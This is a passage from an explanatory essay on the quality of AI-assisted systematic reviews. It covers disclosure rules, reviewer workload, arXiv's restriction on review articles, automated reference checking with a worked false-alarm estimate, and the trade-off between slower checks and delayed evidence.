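CESAR tests tools but not rules such as RAISE. To test those, researchers could take review teams that already use AI and randomly assign them either to follow RAISE or to carry on as before, then plant errors in the models' output and count how many reach the finished reviews. *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews* (Jay, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) is a plan to assess reviews made with AI, which could show how good such reviews are in practice. But if the reviews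 with the best disclosure also turn out to be the most rigorous, the reason may be that careful teams do both.

### More reviews than people can check

Cochrane warns that AI tools could cause a surge in unreliable, biased and low-quality reviews. People have to check these reviews, and the number of checkers does not grow with the number of manuscripts. If looking up one reference takes five minutes, looking up 500 takes about 42 hours, and reading the studies to see whether they support the text takes much longer.

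A leading journal can protect its readers by being selective. According to *Updating Standards for Systematic Reviews* (2026), Laine, the editor of Annals of Internal Medicine, told the National Academies committee that her journal has a deputy editor just for systematic reviews and accepts fewer than 4% of submissions. But a rejected review can still go to a journal with fewer resources for checking.

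In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Its moderators were receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and language models had made such papers quick to write. Under the rule, moderators don't have to work out whether a model wrote a paper or whether the paper is any good. But the rule leaves this work to peer reviewers, who are also short of time, and it delays careful reviews as well as careless ones.

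Governments can also change their contracts. iAfrica reports that the Canadian government began requiring bidders to disclose every intended use of AI after a Deloitte report on health care for a Canadian province turned out to contain false citations. The government also reserved the right to assess the risks before or after awarding a contract. These rules give officials a reason to look more closely, but don't ensure that anyone does.

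### What software can check

Software can do much of the work of looking up references by searching databases for the title, comparing the authors, journal, volume and year, and testing whether the link works. These checks would probably have caught the paper attributed to Keyes, because the link was dead and the named issue of the journal contained no such title.

A reference that the software can't find may still be real, since databases omit many books, government reports and older papers. Suppose 25 of 1,000 manuscripts contain an invented reference, roughly the rate in the Nature study, and the software flags 95% of these but also 5% of the others. It would flag about 24 manuscripts correctly and 49 wrongly. Two-thirds of the warnings would be false alarms, but an editor would have to examine 73 manuscripts instead of 1,000.

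For a journal that wants to know whether the evidence supports the conclusion, checking the references is more useful than detecting AI-written text. George says that detectors now perform well on some measures but remain imperfect. Even a correct detection wouldn't show whether the text is accurate, because a person can misuse a study that a model describes accurately.

Looking up references would not have shown that a review of antidepressants cited in the MAHA report contained nothing about therapy. It might have flagged the study of college students because the report named the wrong journal, but it would not have shown that the participants were too old to support the claim. Another model could compare each claim with its source, as some auditors of research tools do, but it would make errors, so people would still have to check many of the results.

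Reference checks could also make careless work harder to recognise. An invented book alerted Rudge to the wider problems in Deloitte's report. If developers build the same look-up into their research tools, invented references will become rare, and a report that nobody has read critically will lose one of its most obvious warning signs. Journals should still run the checks, because false references are themselves harmful, but they shouldn't treat a clean result as evidence of a careful review.

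### The cost of waiting

Strict checking can also do harm by delaying useful evidence. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* argues that faster reviews could improve care and save lives if they keep the standards that make reviews trustworthy. Readers rely on old reviews until new ones appear, and redoing and updating an old review can change its results, as it did for three of the Cochrane reviews in otto-SR's test.

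Whether a check is worth the delay depends on how long it takes and how often it finds a serious error. Suppose a new review has a 90% chance of being right. If it is right, acting on it would help ten patients a month. If it is wrong, acting on it would harm ten patients a month for three years before anyone noticed. A check that catches half of such errors prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 × 36 = 18 cases of harm. Each month of checking means that an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9 patients miss the benefit. A one-month check is therefore worthwhile, a two-month check breaks even, and a six-month check denies the benefit to three times as many patients as it protects from harm. If the review had a 30% chance of being wrong, even the six-month check would be worthwhile, because it would prevent an average of 54 cases of harm while 42 patients missed the benefit.

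The argument is strongest against slow checks that rarely change a conclusion, perhaps including having a second person reread every study that a well-tested screening model excluded. It is weak against looking up references, which software can do in minutes, or asking an expert to read the main claims. Quick checks could have caught the invented sources in Australia, South Africa and the United States, so those failures don't show that institutions have to choose between speed and accuracy.

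Flemyng and colleagues ask review authors to weigh urgency against the risk of error when writing the protocol, and suggest that AI can make a quick review safer. A single person screening abstracts has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, and a model could act as the second screener where a team can't afford another person.

An institution could also publish urgent findings with a clear warning and finish checking them afterwards. Readers would get the evidence sooner, but they would need to know about any later changes. When the White House stopped marking its corrections to the MAHA report, anyone who had relied on the first version had to compare it with the corrected one to see what had changed.
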